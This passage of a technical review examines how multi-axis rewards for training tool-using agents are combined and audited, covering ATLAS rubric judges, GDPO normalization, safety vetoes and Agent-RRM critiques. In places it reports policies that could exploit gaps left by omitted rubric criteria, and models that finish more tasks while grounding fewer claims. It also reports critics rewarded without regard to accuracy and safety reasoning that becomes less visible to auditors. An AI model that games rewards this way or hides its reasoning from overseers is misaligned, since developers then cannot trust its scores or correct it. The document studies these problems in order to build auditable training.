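Programs can check whether an agent called a tool, but they are poorly suited to questions such as whether it chose the best source for an open-ended request. ATLAS, which Microsoft researchers released in March 2026, uses a judge for such questions. *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues, 2026) uses ATLAS to train small models that work with hundreds of tools.

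For each task, GPT-5 writes twelve criteria with weights from 1 to 10. Five concern task fulfilment, three the choice of tools, two grounding (whether the agent's claims match its tool results) and two the parameters of its tool calls. None is specifically about safety. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B, reads the trajectory and gives each criterion a score $d_i$ from 0 to 1. The reward is

$$R = \sum_{k} \alpha_k\, \frac{\sum_{i \in k} W_i\, d_i}{\sum_{i \in k} W_i},$$

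where $k$ runs over the four categories, $W_i$ is a criterion's weight and $\alpha_k$ is the category's weight. Task fulfilment has the largest $\alpha_k$.

On a test of 104 tasks, training with these rewards raised the task-fulfilment score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B from 2.73 to 3.87 out of 10. Training with the same judge but no rubric raised it to only about 3.2. But the rubric-trained model's grounding score fell from 4.49 to 4.01, while the model trained without a rubric reached 5.62. The rubric-trained model finished more of its tasks but supported fewer of its claims, plausibly because task fulfilment had the most weight. On a second test set, its grounding score rose slightly, from 3.87 to 4.09. A developer who tracked only the total reward could miss either change in grounding.

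ATLAS's judge returns twelve scores without giving reasons. Its instructions tie each score to the percentage of steps that the agent "correctly executed", which makes little sense for a criterion such as naming the right game. Some criteria also combine several requirements. One published rubric covers a request for the top game on the game store Steam and the most popular discussions about it. One of its criteria requires fresh tool calls, timestamps with time zones and a warning that the figures may change. If the judge scores that criterion 0.5, an auditor can't tell what the agent missed.

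*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models' judgments of individual criteria with human labels. On coding trajectories averaging 49,400 tokens, the best model scored 89.4%, where random guessing would score 50%. Qwen3.5-35B, a newer model related to ATLAS's judge and close to it in size, scored 70.8%. In these tests, the models checked one criterion at a time. When they had to check four or five at once, every model tested did worse on coding trajectories, often by more than ten points. ATLAS's judge has to check twelve at once, although its tasks are different.

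Programs do better where they can inspect the result directly. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) had people assess 120 attempts at desktop tasks. Program checks agreed with the human verdict on 113 of them, and a judge that read the agent's log and screenshots agreed on 95. The judge tended to miss small errors, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell. But the programs needed debugging first. In a separate trial of 450 simple tasks, the team traced to program faults 76 disagreements with a reference evaluation, and an automated process repaired 68 of them. Compared with this debugging, RUBAS's filter for nonexistent parameters is a much weaker test of whether a check works.

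Another option is to compare attempts with each other instead of scoring each one against written criteria. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) have a judge compare every pair among four attempts and choose the safer and more appropriate one. Each attempt's main reward is its number of wins, with ties counting as half. The judge can therefore separate attempts that a safe-or-unsafe label would treat alike. This training reduced one model's score on a test of harmful tasks from 0.18 to 0.09. However, the comparisons give an auditor only six preferences per group of four attempts, with no record of which action decided each preference.

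### What a pass/fail record can establish

RUBAS produces no written rationale, but its record can be more useful than one. With the trajectory, rubric, task label and penalty settings, an auditor can rerun each program, see which criterion failed and recompute the reward. Qwen3Guard runs at a temperature of zero, meaning without random sampling, so its refusal verdict should also be largely repeatable. The score is calculated from the listed criteria, which leaves little room for the stated reasons to differ from the real ones.

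The record is even better if it includes the evidence. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, stores the evidence for each verdict, such as a log entry or a file snapshot, so an auditor can trace a total score back to a particular action.

A correct calculation can still rest on a poor criterion. To catch leaks of private data, RUBAS's template includes a pattern that searches for "password", "credit card", "CVV" or "SSN". An agent could send a card number without any of those words and pass, while a harmless message about resetting a password would fail. The pass/fail entry would look the same as one from a well-designed check, so an auditor has to read the pattern.

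Missing criteria are harder to spot. GPT-5.1 is instructed to enable only the checks that matter for the task, and an axis that it leaves out adds nothing to the reward. The record doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 judged a missing check unnecessary or overlooked it. An omitted criterion can leave a factual error unchecked, as *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates, and a policy may learn to exploit the gap. Unnecessary criteria are also a problem. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) warns that "phantom criteria", requirements that the task never stated, penalise agents that did what the user asked. The timestamp criterion in ATLAS's Steam rubric looks like an example. The user never requested timestamps, but the criterion has a weight of 10, the same as identifying the right game.

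To test their criteria, Loye and colleagues had people correct GPT-5.1's rubrics for 200 tasks, then scored eight attempts at each task with both the original and corrected rubrics. The average scores differed by about 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1, and by 0.19 on sensitive tasks. When GPT-5.1 generated the rubrics repeatedly, the scores differed by about 0.12, so overall the human corrections changed the scores no more than regenerating the rubrics did.

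This is encouraging, but the people started from GPT-5.1's drafts and may have missed what those drafts left out. The test also compared each task's average over eight attempts, whereas GRPO learns from the differences between attempts. Two rubrics could give the same average but score different attempts highest. Consistency also doesn't show that the criteria are right. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports that rubrics from the same model tend to be consistent with each other but differ considerably from those of other models.

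Evidence from single answers suggests that the choice of criteria matters a great deal. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave judges 1,147 difficult pairs of answers and found a 27% accuracy gap between judges using their own criteria and judges using criteria written by people. The models checked explicit instructions well but often missed unstated needs, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. A pass/fail record of such a tour could therefore be correct on every line but omit rest breaks.

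## GDPO: combining several rewards into one training signal

RUBAS adds its weighted axis scores into one number before GRPO compares the attempts, as do most systems that train on several rewards. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA showed that adding the rewards before this comparison discards information. Their alternative, GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), rescales each reward separately before adding them.

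### What the sum loses

An agent attempts a task twice, and each attempt can earn two yes/no rewards, one for the correct tool call and one for the correct format. If the attempts' totals are 0 and 1, their standard deviation is about 0.707 and their advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, both the gap between them and the standard deviation double, so the advantages stay the same. An attempt that earns both rewards therefore gets no more credit than one that earns a single reward.

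| Totals | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.707, 0.707 | −0.707, 0.707 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.707, 0.707 | −0.707, 0.707 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.707, 0.707 | −1.414, 1.414 |

*BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO assigns the same advantage to any two combinations of rewards with the same weighted total if the rest of the group is unchanged.

Adding rewards before normalizing them can also amplify noise. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that when one reward tends to rise as another falls, the totals barely differ, so dividing by their tiny standard deviation turns small differences into large advantages.

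### Rescaling each reward first

For attempt $j$ at task $i$, GDPO calculates an advantage for each reward $k$ and adds these advantages with weights $w_k$. It then rescales the result across the batch, meaning all the attempts at all the tasks in the same training update:

$$A_k^{(i,j)} = \frac{r_k^{(i,j)} - \text{mean}_j(r_k^{(i,j)})}{\text{std}_j(r_k^{(i,j)})}, \qquad A^{(i,j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(i,j)},$$

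$$\hat{A}^{(i,j)} = \frac{A^{(i,j)} - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The batch step stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, some of the team's training runs failed to converge.

GDPO doesn't automatically separate the two flawed bookings in the airline example. Suppose each of the four criteria is its own reward with a weight of 1. Two of the four attempts bought a refundable ticket and two got permission, so missing either criterion costs the same. Attempt B (no permission) and attempt C (wrong ticket) still tie at zero. But if attempt D had also got permission, the advantages before the batch step would be:

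| Attempt | Refundable | Price | Permission | Accurate message | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 3.37 |
| B | 0.87 | 0.50 | −1.50 | −0.50 | −0.63 |
| C | −0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.37 |
| D | −0.87 | −1.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −2.37 |

Attempt B now ranks below attempt C because B is the only attempt that booked without permission. In a large group, if a share $p$ of the attempts meet a criterion, missing it lowers an attempt's advantage by about $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, and meeting it raises the advantage by about $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. Failing the permission criterion therefore lowers the advantage more here than failing the refundability criterion, although the two have equal weights.

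GDPO still leaves some attempts tied. If three attempts each meet exactly one of two equally weighted criteria, their final advantages are all zero, because each attempt's gain on one criterion cancels its loss on the other. This contradicts Liu and colleagues, who write that GDPO gives the three attempts non-zero advantages.

### Tool calls, mathematics and code

The tool-calling experiment used 4,000 training examples and two small models. One reward, from −3 to 3, compared the policy's tool calls with reference calls, and the other, 0 or 1, checked the output format. Neither scored a whole trajectory. The table gives averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

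| Model and training | Accuracy (%) | Multi-turn accuracy (%) | Correct format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, before training | 17.9 | 0.1 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 2.0 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 2.5 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, before training | 31.9 | 1.4 | 58.4 |
| GRPO | 39.2 | 3.1 | 81.6 |
| GDPO | 40.9 | 4.6 | 82.2 |

GDPO's lead is modest, and neither model became much use on multi-turn tasks, which are the closest to an agent's work.

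Dropping the division by the standard deviation is a simpler way to give totals of 0 and 2 twice the advantages of 0 and 1, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way never learned the format, plausibly because the format reward was too small relative to the correctness reward. When several attempts are equally correct and differ only in format, the division enlarges that difference to the same scale as correctness differences in other groups. Without it, a format difference of 1 is combined with correctness differences of up to 6 elsewhere in the batch.

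The mathematics experiment added an efficiency reward, which was 1 if the response stayed within 4,000 tokens and 0 otherwise. The other reward was 1 for a correct answer. The team trained three models on about 40,000 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each. On AIME, one of the more challenging of the five tests, the results were:

| Accuracy / responses over the limit (%) | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
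|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 / 91.5 | 23.1 / 10.8 | 29.4 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 / 85.6 | 50.2 / 2.1 | 53.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 / 71.3 | 54.6 / 2.5 | 56.9 / 0.1 |

GRPO and GDPO both made the models far more concise but reduced their accuracy on AIME, though GDPO reduced it less. GDPO also left fewer over-long responses than GRPO on all five tests for all three models. Its accuracy advantage was less consistent. For the two larger models, GDPO was more accurate in five of ten comparisons, GRPO in four, and they tied in one.

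For code, the team trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with rewards for passing test cases and for brevity, and sometimes a third for code that runs without errors. With two rewards, GDPO's test-case pass rate was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's. With three, the pass rates were almost equal, but GDPO produced fewer over-long responses and fewer bugs on all four benchmarks.

### Why a smaller weight may not restrain an easy reward

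Keeping a response short is much easier than solving a competition problem. In the mathematics runs, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. To counter this, Liu and colleagues tried several smaller weights for length on DeepSeek-R1-7B. Before training, the model scored 55.4% on AIME and exceeded the length limit in 85.6% of its responses.

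| Accuracy / over the limit (%) | Length weight 1 | Length weight 0.5 | Length weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.2 / 2.1 | 52.1 / 2.3 | 53.3 / 4.9 |
| GDPO | 53.1 / 0.2 | 53.8 / 0.8 | 54.7 / 3.9 |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3 / 29.2 | 56.5 / 43.8 | 56.8 / 51.2 |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7 / 12.3 | 57.7 / 32.1 | 57.7 / 32.8 |

Halving the weight barely changed the number of over-long responses. Even at a quarter of the original weight, at least 95% of responses stayed within the limit, and accuracy remained below its starting point.

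Part of the reason is that all 16 attempts at a hard problem may be wrong, so that they differ only in length. GRPO divides each total's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation of the totals. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.25 shrinks both by the same factor, so a short wrong answer gets the same advantage at either weight. GDPO does apply the smaller weight, but the correctness advantages in such a group are all zero, so they don't offset the push toward shorter answers.

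The lower half of the table shows a better remedy, which is to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one:

$$\tilde{r}_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the response is within the limit and correct,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A group of wrong answers now gets zero on both rewards, so it doesn't push the policy toward shorter responses. With this change and equal weights, GDPO raised accuracy above its starting point and cut over-long responses from 85.6% to 12.3%. GRPO came within a percentage point of that accuracy at the lowest weight, but about half of its responses were too long.

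The conditional reward makes the record harder to interpret, because a length reward of zero may mean either that the response was too long or that it was wrong. An auditor therefore also needs the raw length.

A test on a larger model gave similar results. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) used GDPO to train a 30-billion-parameter Cohere model with rewards for correctness, reasoning quality and conciseness. With equal weights, the average response shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 0.711 to 0.559. A correctness weight 25 times the others brought accuracy back only to 0.700. A simpler baseline, which added the rewards but set those for reasoning quality and conciseness to zero on wrong answers, reached 0.734. Jang and colleagues didn't test GDPO with conditional rewards, which is the version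 Liu and colleagues recommend, so the comparison isn't evidence against that version.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training runs, also advises making secondary rewards conditional on correctness. None of its four GDPO variants beat a baseline that did this. This evidence is weaker because one variant ran out of memory and another was unstable.

### Efficiency in a tool-using agent

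Agarwal and colleagues, whose judge compares pairs of trajectories for safety, also include efficiency in the reward:

$$R = r_{\text{align}} + r_{\text{format}} - \max\left(0, \frac{L-400}{400}\right).$$

Here $r_{\text{align}}$ is the number of comparisons that the trajectory wins, from 0 to 3, $r_{\text{format}}$ ranges from 0 to 2, and $L$ is the number of tokens in a turn. The length penalty is zero for turns of up to 400 tokens, 0.5 at 600 tokens, and 1 at 800.

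The formula therefore lets brevity compensate for a worse safety result. Suppose two trajectories are perfectly formatted. One beats all three of its rivals in the safety comparisons but loses a point to the 800-token penalty, so its reward is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4. The other wins only two comparisons but stays under 400 tokens, so its reward is also 4. The penalty has no upper limit, but an agent can avoid it by spreading its work over many short turns.

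After training, Qwen3-4B's average turn on harmless tasks fell from 1,172 tokens to 262, and its completion rate on a separate set of harmless tasks rose from 44% to 85%. Phi-4's turns, which averaged only about 230 tokens before training, also became shorter, while Qwen2.5-7B's grew from 124 tokens to 182. Agarwal and colleagues did not train any model without the penalty, so how much it contributed to these changes is unknown.

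Efficiency can also leave an auditor with less to read. The method gives agents an optional block for safety reasoning, but the trained Qwen3-4B used it on only 0.1% of turns. Its safety reasoning instead appeared in its general reasoning, which had shrunk by about three quarters on harmless tasks.

### When safety is one term in a sum

GDPO still adds its advantages together, so a good result on one axis can compensate for a bad result on another. Suppose an attempt has an advantage of 1 on each of four axes and −1.5 on a fifth, safety. Its total is 2.5, and training makes the whole attempt more likely, including the unsafe step.

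Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, object to this in training agents to talk with people who have dementia. "Safety failures cannot be traded against task progress," they write. Their method, T²-GRPO, takes safety out of the sum. A judge reads each trajectory and sets $c = 1$ if it finds a serious violation, such as giving the patient unsafe permission, and $c = 0$ otherwise. The advantage at turn $t$ is

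$$A_t = \mathbf{1}[c=0]\,A_t^{\text{perf}} - \lambda c,$$

where $A_t^{\text{perf}}$ combines all the other rewards and $\lambda$ is a fixed penalty. A violation erases any credit for good care and makes every turn of the trajectory less likely.

The team trained a 9-billion-parameter model with a simulated patient and tested it on 200 new scenarios. Violations occurred in 11.5% of trajectories with GRPO and 7.6% with GDPO. Adding only the veto to GDPO reduced violations to 2.8%, while the caregiving quality score fell from 0.74 to 0.72. The full method also rewards each turn that reduces the patient's distress or resistance, and ranks attempts instead of dividing by the standard deviation. Its violation rate was 2.1% and its quality score was 0.82. Without the veto, its violation rate was 6.8%, so the veto accounts for most of the safety gain.

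A violating trajectory is certain to get a lower advantage than a clean one in the same group only if $\lambda$ is large enough, though Song and colleagues say this always happens. A clean trajectory that ranks last on all five other rewards has an advantage of −5, so a smaller penalty would leave the violating trajectory with a higher advantage. The veto also relies on a single yes-or-no verdict, so a false alarm overrides everything else in a good trajectory's record.

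Vetoes can reduce performance when the requirement is a matter of quality. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining rubric scores for single open-ended answers, not trajectories. On three models, a veto rule scored 3.3 to 4.3 points lower on average than equal weights.

Lexicographic ordering applies the same rule against compensation to every axis. Developers rank the objectives, and a lower one matters only once an attempt has satisfied those above it, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Jang and colleagues first train specialist models for the different objectives. For each attempt by the model they want to improve, they find the highest-ranked objective that the attempt fails, then train the model to imitate the specialist for that objective. They also remove the parts of the correction that conflict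 with higher-ranked specialists.

With two specialists, this raised accuracy from 0.711 to 0.745 and kept 46.9% of the conciseness specialist's improvement. With four, accuracy reached 0.748, but verification and reasoning efficiency, both lower in the order, ended slightly below where they started. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that strict ordering can leave later objectives with too little training signal, since an attempt must pass every earlier check before it counts toward them. A veto avoids this by protecting one axis and allowing a high score on any of the others to offset a low score on another.

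The ordering leaves an unusually clear record, because one named objective determines each attempt's correction. If the airline put permission first and refundability second, attempt B would go to the permission specialist and attempt C to the refundability specialist. But the correction comes from the specialist's token probabilities, which don't show what was wrong with the attempt.

### When one axis improves and another declines

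*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) reports how often joint training harms an objective. Lu and Jiang count interference when one objective falls clearly from its peak while another improves. On a mathematics test with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, they trained three small models with nine established ways of combining objectives and one of their own. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the objective harmed each time. Eighteen of the 19 involved the two Qwen2.5 models, so the outcome depends heavily on the model. The study did not test GDPO, and its models wrote single answers.

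Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one reward, so Lu and Jiang also trained on accuracy alone. Qwen2.5-1.5B then finished at 0.535, compared with 0.359 when it trained on all three rewards with fixed weights. Most of the loss therefore came from combining the objectives.

They explain such losses with a formula for one small update. If $s$ is the combined score and $\eta$ the step size, the expected change in objective $m$ is approximately

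$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Cov}(r_m, s)\big], \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_j \lambda_j \operatorname{Cov}(r_m, r_j),$$

where the covariance is across attempts at the same task and $\lambda_j$ is the weight of objective $j$. An objective improves if attempts with high combined scores also tend to score well on it. If it has a small spread, or tends to fall when the others rise, a positive weight may not be enough. On an instruction-following test, helpfulness had a negative covariance with the total on about 42% of prompts. It declined by 0.04, while compliance with the stated constraints rose by 0.19.

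Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. At its strongest setting, it raised final accuracy on the mathematics test from 0.358 to 0.435 but somewhat reduced conciseness.

### Recording each axis's influence

Equal weights in a configuration file don't guarantee that two axes had equal influence on training. *Decomposer* (2026) notes that when developers add rewards before normalizing them, the ones that vary most can dominate the advantage even if others have substantial weights. Under GDPO, an axis's influence depends on how many attempts in the group met its criterion. Under either method, if every attempt in a group scores the same on an axis, that axis doesn't affect the comparison, whatever its weight.

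Developers should therefore save each axis's advantage as well as the scores and weights. In the altered booking example, attempt B's record would be 0.87 for refundability, 0.50 for price, −1.50 for permission and −0.50 for accuracy. An auditor could see that the missing permission was the main reason the update discouraged the attempt. Developers can split GRPO's advantage in the same way, by dividing each axis's weighted difference from its group average by the standard deviation of the totals.

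Recomputing GDPO's final advantage also requires the mean and standard deviation of the batch, so the scores for one task are no longer enough. The record should include any condition or veto that applied. It should also include the exact formula, because new variants keep appearing, such as *CorrGRPO* (2026), which adjusts the rescaling for correlations between rewards. If the weights change during training, the auditor needs their values at each update. COVER raised accuracy's share of the total weight to 74% in its strongest mathematics runs, and *Focal Reward* recalculates the weights for every group of attempts, giving more weight to criteria that the best attempts still miss.

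Even a complete record of advantages covers only the direction of each update. In one of Lu and Jiang's summarisation runs, the reward for covering the source text fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, even though its covariance was negative on only about 2% of prompts. To catch such a collapse, an auditor needs test scores for each axis throughout training and some of the outputs.

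## Agent-RRM: written critiques of an agent's work

A record of advantages shows how strongly each axis influenced the policy, but not what the agent did wrong. Agent-RRM (Agent Reasoning Reward Model), released in January 2026 by researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Meituan, writes a critique of the agent's mistakes for every trajectory it scores. The policy can retry the task with the critique as input, so the critique can affect training directly as well as through the score.

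### An analysis, a critique and one score

Agent-RRM reads a question and the agent's trajectory, but not the correct answer. It first writes an analysis of the reasoning and tool use, then a short critique for the agent, and finally a score from 0 to 1. The analysis and critique make up its rationale, but the agent receives only the critique.

To train Agent-RRM, Fan and colleagues collected trajectories from eight models of varying ability and had a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, write an analysis, critique and score for each. They instructed it to look for faults such as missing or pointless tool calls, unverified guesses and invented file names. The 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B first learned to imitate 28,000 of these examples, then trained with GRPO on a set of 90,000.

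Fan and colleagues write that the second stage refines the rationales and calibrates the scores, but they don't say what that stage rewarded. An auditor would want to know because, if the reward depended only on the score, the critiques could have become less accurate while the scores improved. Similarly, the judge that Chen and colleagues trained on final choices alone got worse at judging individual criteria.

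Agent-RRM's output has several parts but only one score, so a score of 0.4 could reflect any mixture of faults. The instructions cover efficiency (unnecessary tool calls) and factuality (unverified claims) but don't mention safety.

### Three ways to use the output

Fan and colleagues tested Agent-RRM with agents that can search the web, open pages, run Python and read files, images and audio. The simplest version, Reagent-C, does not train the policy. The agent attempts a question, reads Agent-RRM's critique and tries again, and only the second attempt counts.

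Reagent-R ignores the critique and adds the score to the training reward:

$$R = R_{\text{rule}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{model}},$$

where $R_{\text{rule}}$ checks the final answer and $R_{\text{model}}$ is Agent-RRM's score. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, every correct attempt beats every wrong one, and the score only ranks attempts within those two groups.

The small weight on Agent-RRM's scores is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because when every attempt at a question is wrong, those scores alone determine the update, as response length did in the GDPO experiments.

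Reagent-U combines the score and the critique. The policy makes several first attempts at a question, and Agent-RRM critiques each one. The policy then makes a second attempt using the first attempt and its critique. Training scores all the attempts with the same formula and compares them in one pool. After training, the agent works without critiques.

One published case, from Reagent-C, shows an attempt, a critique and a retry. Reagent-U collects its attempts in the same way. The question is from GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants. The agent must identify a catastrophe that the website Phys.org covered on 15 July 2008, find its explosive force in Encyclopaedia Britannica and name the US nuclear test with the same yield.

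1. The agent's search turns up the Tunguska explosion of 1908, with estimates of 15 megatons and of 3.5 to 5 megatons. It assumes 5 without opening Britannica and answers "Cannikin", the name of a 5-megaton test.
2. The critique objects that the agent never opened the Phys.org article or the Britannica page, so the yield was an assumption.
3. On the second attempt, the agent opens Britannica, finds a figure of up to 15 megatons and correctly answers "Bravo".

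Suppose that Reagent-U trained on this question with only two first attempts and their retries. With invented scores, the calculation would be:

| Attempt | Correct | Agent-RRM's score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, "Cannikin" | 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.55 |
| Its retry, "Bravo" | 1 | 0.8 | 1.24 | 1.50 |
| Another first attempt, wrong | 0 | 0.5 | 0.15 | −0.45 |
| Its retry, also wrong | 0 | 0.4 | 0.12 | −0.50 |

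The update makes the successful retry more likely, but only when the failed attempt and the critique are in the model's context. It isn't obvious that this should help an agent without a critique. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts improved the second but did little for the first. One of their remedies trains the model to produce the revised answer directly from the original question. Their experiments used single answers to puzzles, mathematics problems and writing tasks. In Reagent-U, the shared pool may help first attempts, because good retries raise the average they have to beat.

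### Results

All the agents in the table use Qwen3-8B. The first two rows involve no further training.

| Accuracy (%) | GAIA | WebWalkerQA | xbench | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 21.4 | 29.0 | 9.0 | 53.6 |
| Critique and second attempt (Reagent-C) | 25.2 | 35.5 | 15.0 | 61.6 |
| Trained without Agent-RRM | 34.0 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 61.6 |
| Trained with the score (Reagent-R) | 36.9 | 45.3 | 41.0 | 72.8 |
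| Trained with score and critiques (Reagent-U) | 43.7 | 46.2 | 43.0 | 76.8 |

On the 103 text-only GAIA tasks, the agent trained without Agent-RRM solved 35, Reagent-R, which was trained with the score, solved 38, and the agent trained with both the score and critiques solved 45. The gain of three tasks from the score could easily be chance, and Reagent-R solved three fewer medium-difficulty tasks than the agent trained without Agent-RRM. The further gain of seven tasks with critiques is more substantial, though Fan and colleagues don't report repeated training runs.

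On other benchmarks, the score helped more than the critiques did. On WebWalkerQA, which tests finding information by navigating websites, the score added 1.8 percentage points and the critiques another 0.9. On xbench, a set of search tasks, the score added 9 points and the critiques another 2.

Fan and colleagues also varied the weight of the score on xbench and a mathematics test. Performance levelled off between 0.2 and 0.4 and fell slightly at 0.5, perhaps because a larger weight shifts emphasis away from finishing the task. They acknowledge that they tested mainly 8-billion-parameter models on standard benchmarks, so the results may not carry over to larger models or open-ended work.

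### Useful critiques and true critiques

Agents do better with critiques and second attempts than without either. Fan and colleagues say the better second attempts validate Agent-RRM's ability to diagnose errors, but no agent got a second attempt without a critique, or with a standard request to check its work, so the results don't show how much the critiques themselves helped. Reagent-U also learns from two attempts for every one that Reagent-R would make, so the extra practice could account for some of its lead.

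In the other published case, four painters work three-eighths of a day, every day for three weeks, and the agent must find how many hours each one worked. It calculates 189 hours, then wrongly divides by four and answers 47.25. The critique correctly identifies the first Python call as wasted because it lacked a print statement, but doesn't mention the division that made the answer wrong. The agent still gets the right answer on its second attempt, after considering whether it should divide by four.

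*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) includes the missing kind of control, though for mathematics problems rather than agents. A teacher model lists the errors in a small student model's solution, the student rewrites the solution from the last error onward, and training uses the rewrite. A student trained with the critique and the correct answer as feedback averaged 54.6% on six tests. One trained with generic feedback averaged 53.1%, still about three points above one trained without rewriting. The teacher probably still chose where each rewrite began in the generic-feedback version, which would have helped. In a separate check, the teacher looked for errors without knowing the correct answer, and another model judged 73% to 81% of the flagged errors to be real.

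For tool-using agents, there is better evidence that the content of a critique matters. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a critic model mark each wrong step in an agent's trajectories, explain the mistake and supply a better action. They then trained the agent to write this material itself. Training on the explanations alone beat training on the corrected actions alone by an average of 5.0 percentage points across eight combinations of model and environment. One small model's result on WebShop, a simulated online store, accounts for nearly half of that average.

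Zeng and colleagues also hid the reference actions and evaluation criteria from the critic, which lowered the trained agents' success rate on airline and retail tasks from *τ²-Bench* by an average of 7.5 points. This suggests that better-informed critiques are more useful, and Agent-RRM isn't given the correct answer. But a less informed critic probably also marks the wrong turns and suggests worse actions, so the drop doesn't isolate the value of a true explanation.

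A false critique can do lasting damage if the policy learns to follow it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with written feedback, warns that models may learn to follow critiques indiscriminately. The critic's own training can add to this risk. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) rewards a critic according to whether the agent it advises completes the task, which gives it no direct incentive to describe mistakes accurately. One of the rewards tested in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) comes from a judge that compares the answers before and after revision without seeing the critique, so a false critique could earn the full reward.

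*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026), which trains models to build web pages, gives its critic one reward for correctly identifying which requirements a page fails and a separate reward for how much the page improves after revision. An auditor can then see whether a critic's reward came from accurate criticism or from improvements to the page.

### Rewarding reasoning that helps

Agent-RRM's single score makes it hard to tell which fault mattered. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that scores five dimensions separately. For mathematical reasoning, these are understanding of the problem, strategy, coherence, calculation and support for the answer. The judge also gives a total score and explains its reason in one to three sentences.

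This judge only prepares training data. It grades sound reasoning for about 6,000 mathematics and coding problems, and versions of that reasoning that contain errors planted by another prompt. A separate reward model learns to predict the scores and outputs only numbers. Its training does not use the judge's written reasons, which come after the scores, as in RewardAgent's factuality check.

The training method, TraceLift, uses two models. A planner writes reasoning, and an executor, which training leaves unchanged, reads it and produces the final answer or program. The planner's reward is

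$$R = 0.5\,V + 0.5\,s\,u, \qquad u = p_{\text{with}} - p_{\text{without}}.$$

Here $V$ is 1 if the executor's result is correct and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is the reward model's quality score, from 0 to 1. The uplift $u$ is the executor's success rate with the planner's reasoning minus its success rate without any. The main experiments estimate each rate from three tries.

Suppose the executor succeeds in all three tries with the reasoning and in one of three without it. The uplift is 0.67, and a quality score of 0.9 gives a reward of 0.80. If the reasoning lowers the success rate from two in three to zero, the same quality score gives a reward of −0.30, while a quality score of 0.2 gives −0.07. Reasoning that misleads the executor is therefore penalized more when its quality score is higher. If the reasoning doesn't change the executor's success rate, its quality score has no effect on the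 reward.

Han and colleagues trained three small models on mathematics and coding problems, without tools. TraceLift beat training on correctness alone by 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points on coding tests and 0.8 to 4.5 points on mathematics. They then changed parts of the reward for one model, Qwen2.5-7B:

| Reward | Average on four coding tests (%) |
|---|---|
| Correctness only | 52.28 |
| Correctness plus quality, without uplift | 51.55 |
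| Quality times uplift, without correctness | 52.69 |
| Full formula, with a prompted judge supplying the quality score | 51.55 |
| Full formula, with the trained reward model | 54.89 |

Adding a quality score without checking whether the reasoning helped gave slightly worse results than using no quality score. The prompted judge, a general-purpose model with the same rubric, gave a perfect total to 573 of 600 samples, so its scores rarely distinguished better reasoning from worse. A developer who saw only the detailed rubric could easily have missed this.

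### Neither project tests the judge's rationales

Neither Fan and colleagues nor Han and colleagues compare their judge's rationales with human judgements. RationaleRM, a later case, does compare rationales with human reasons. Han and colleagues test their reward model on new mathematics problems, where it scores the original reasoning above a flawed version in 99.15% of pairs. But the flaws come from the same process as those in the training data, and the test covers only the model's scores, not its rationales.

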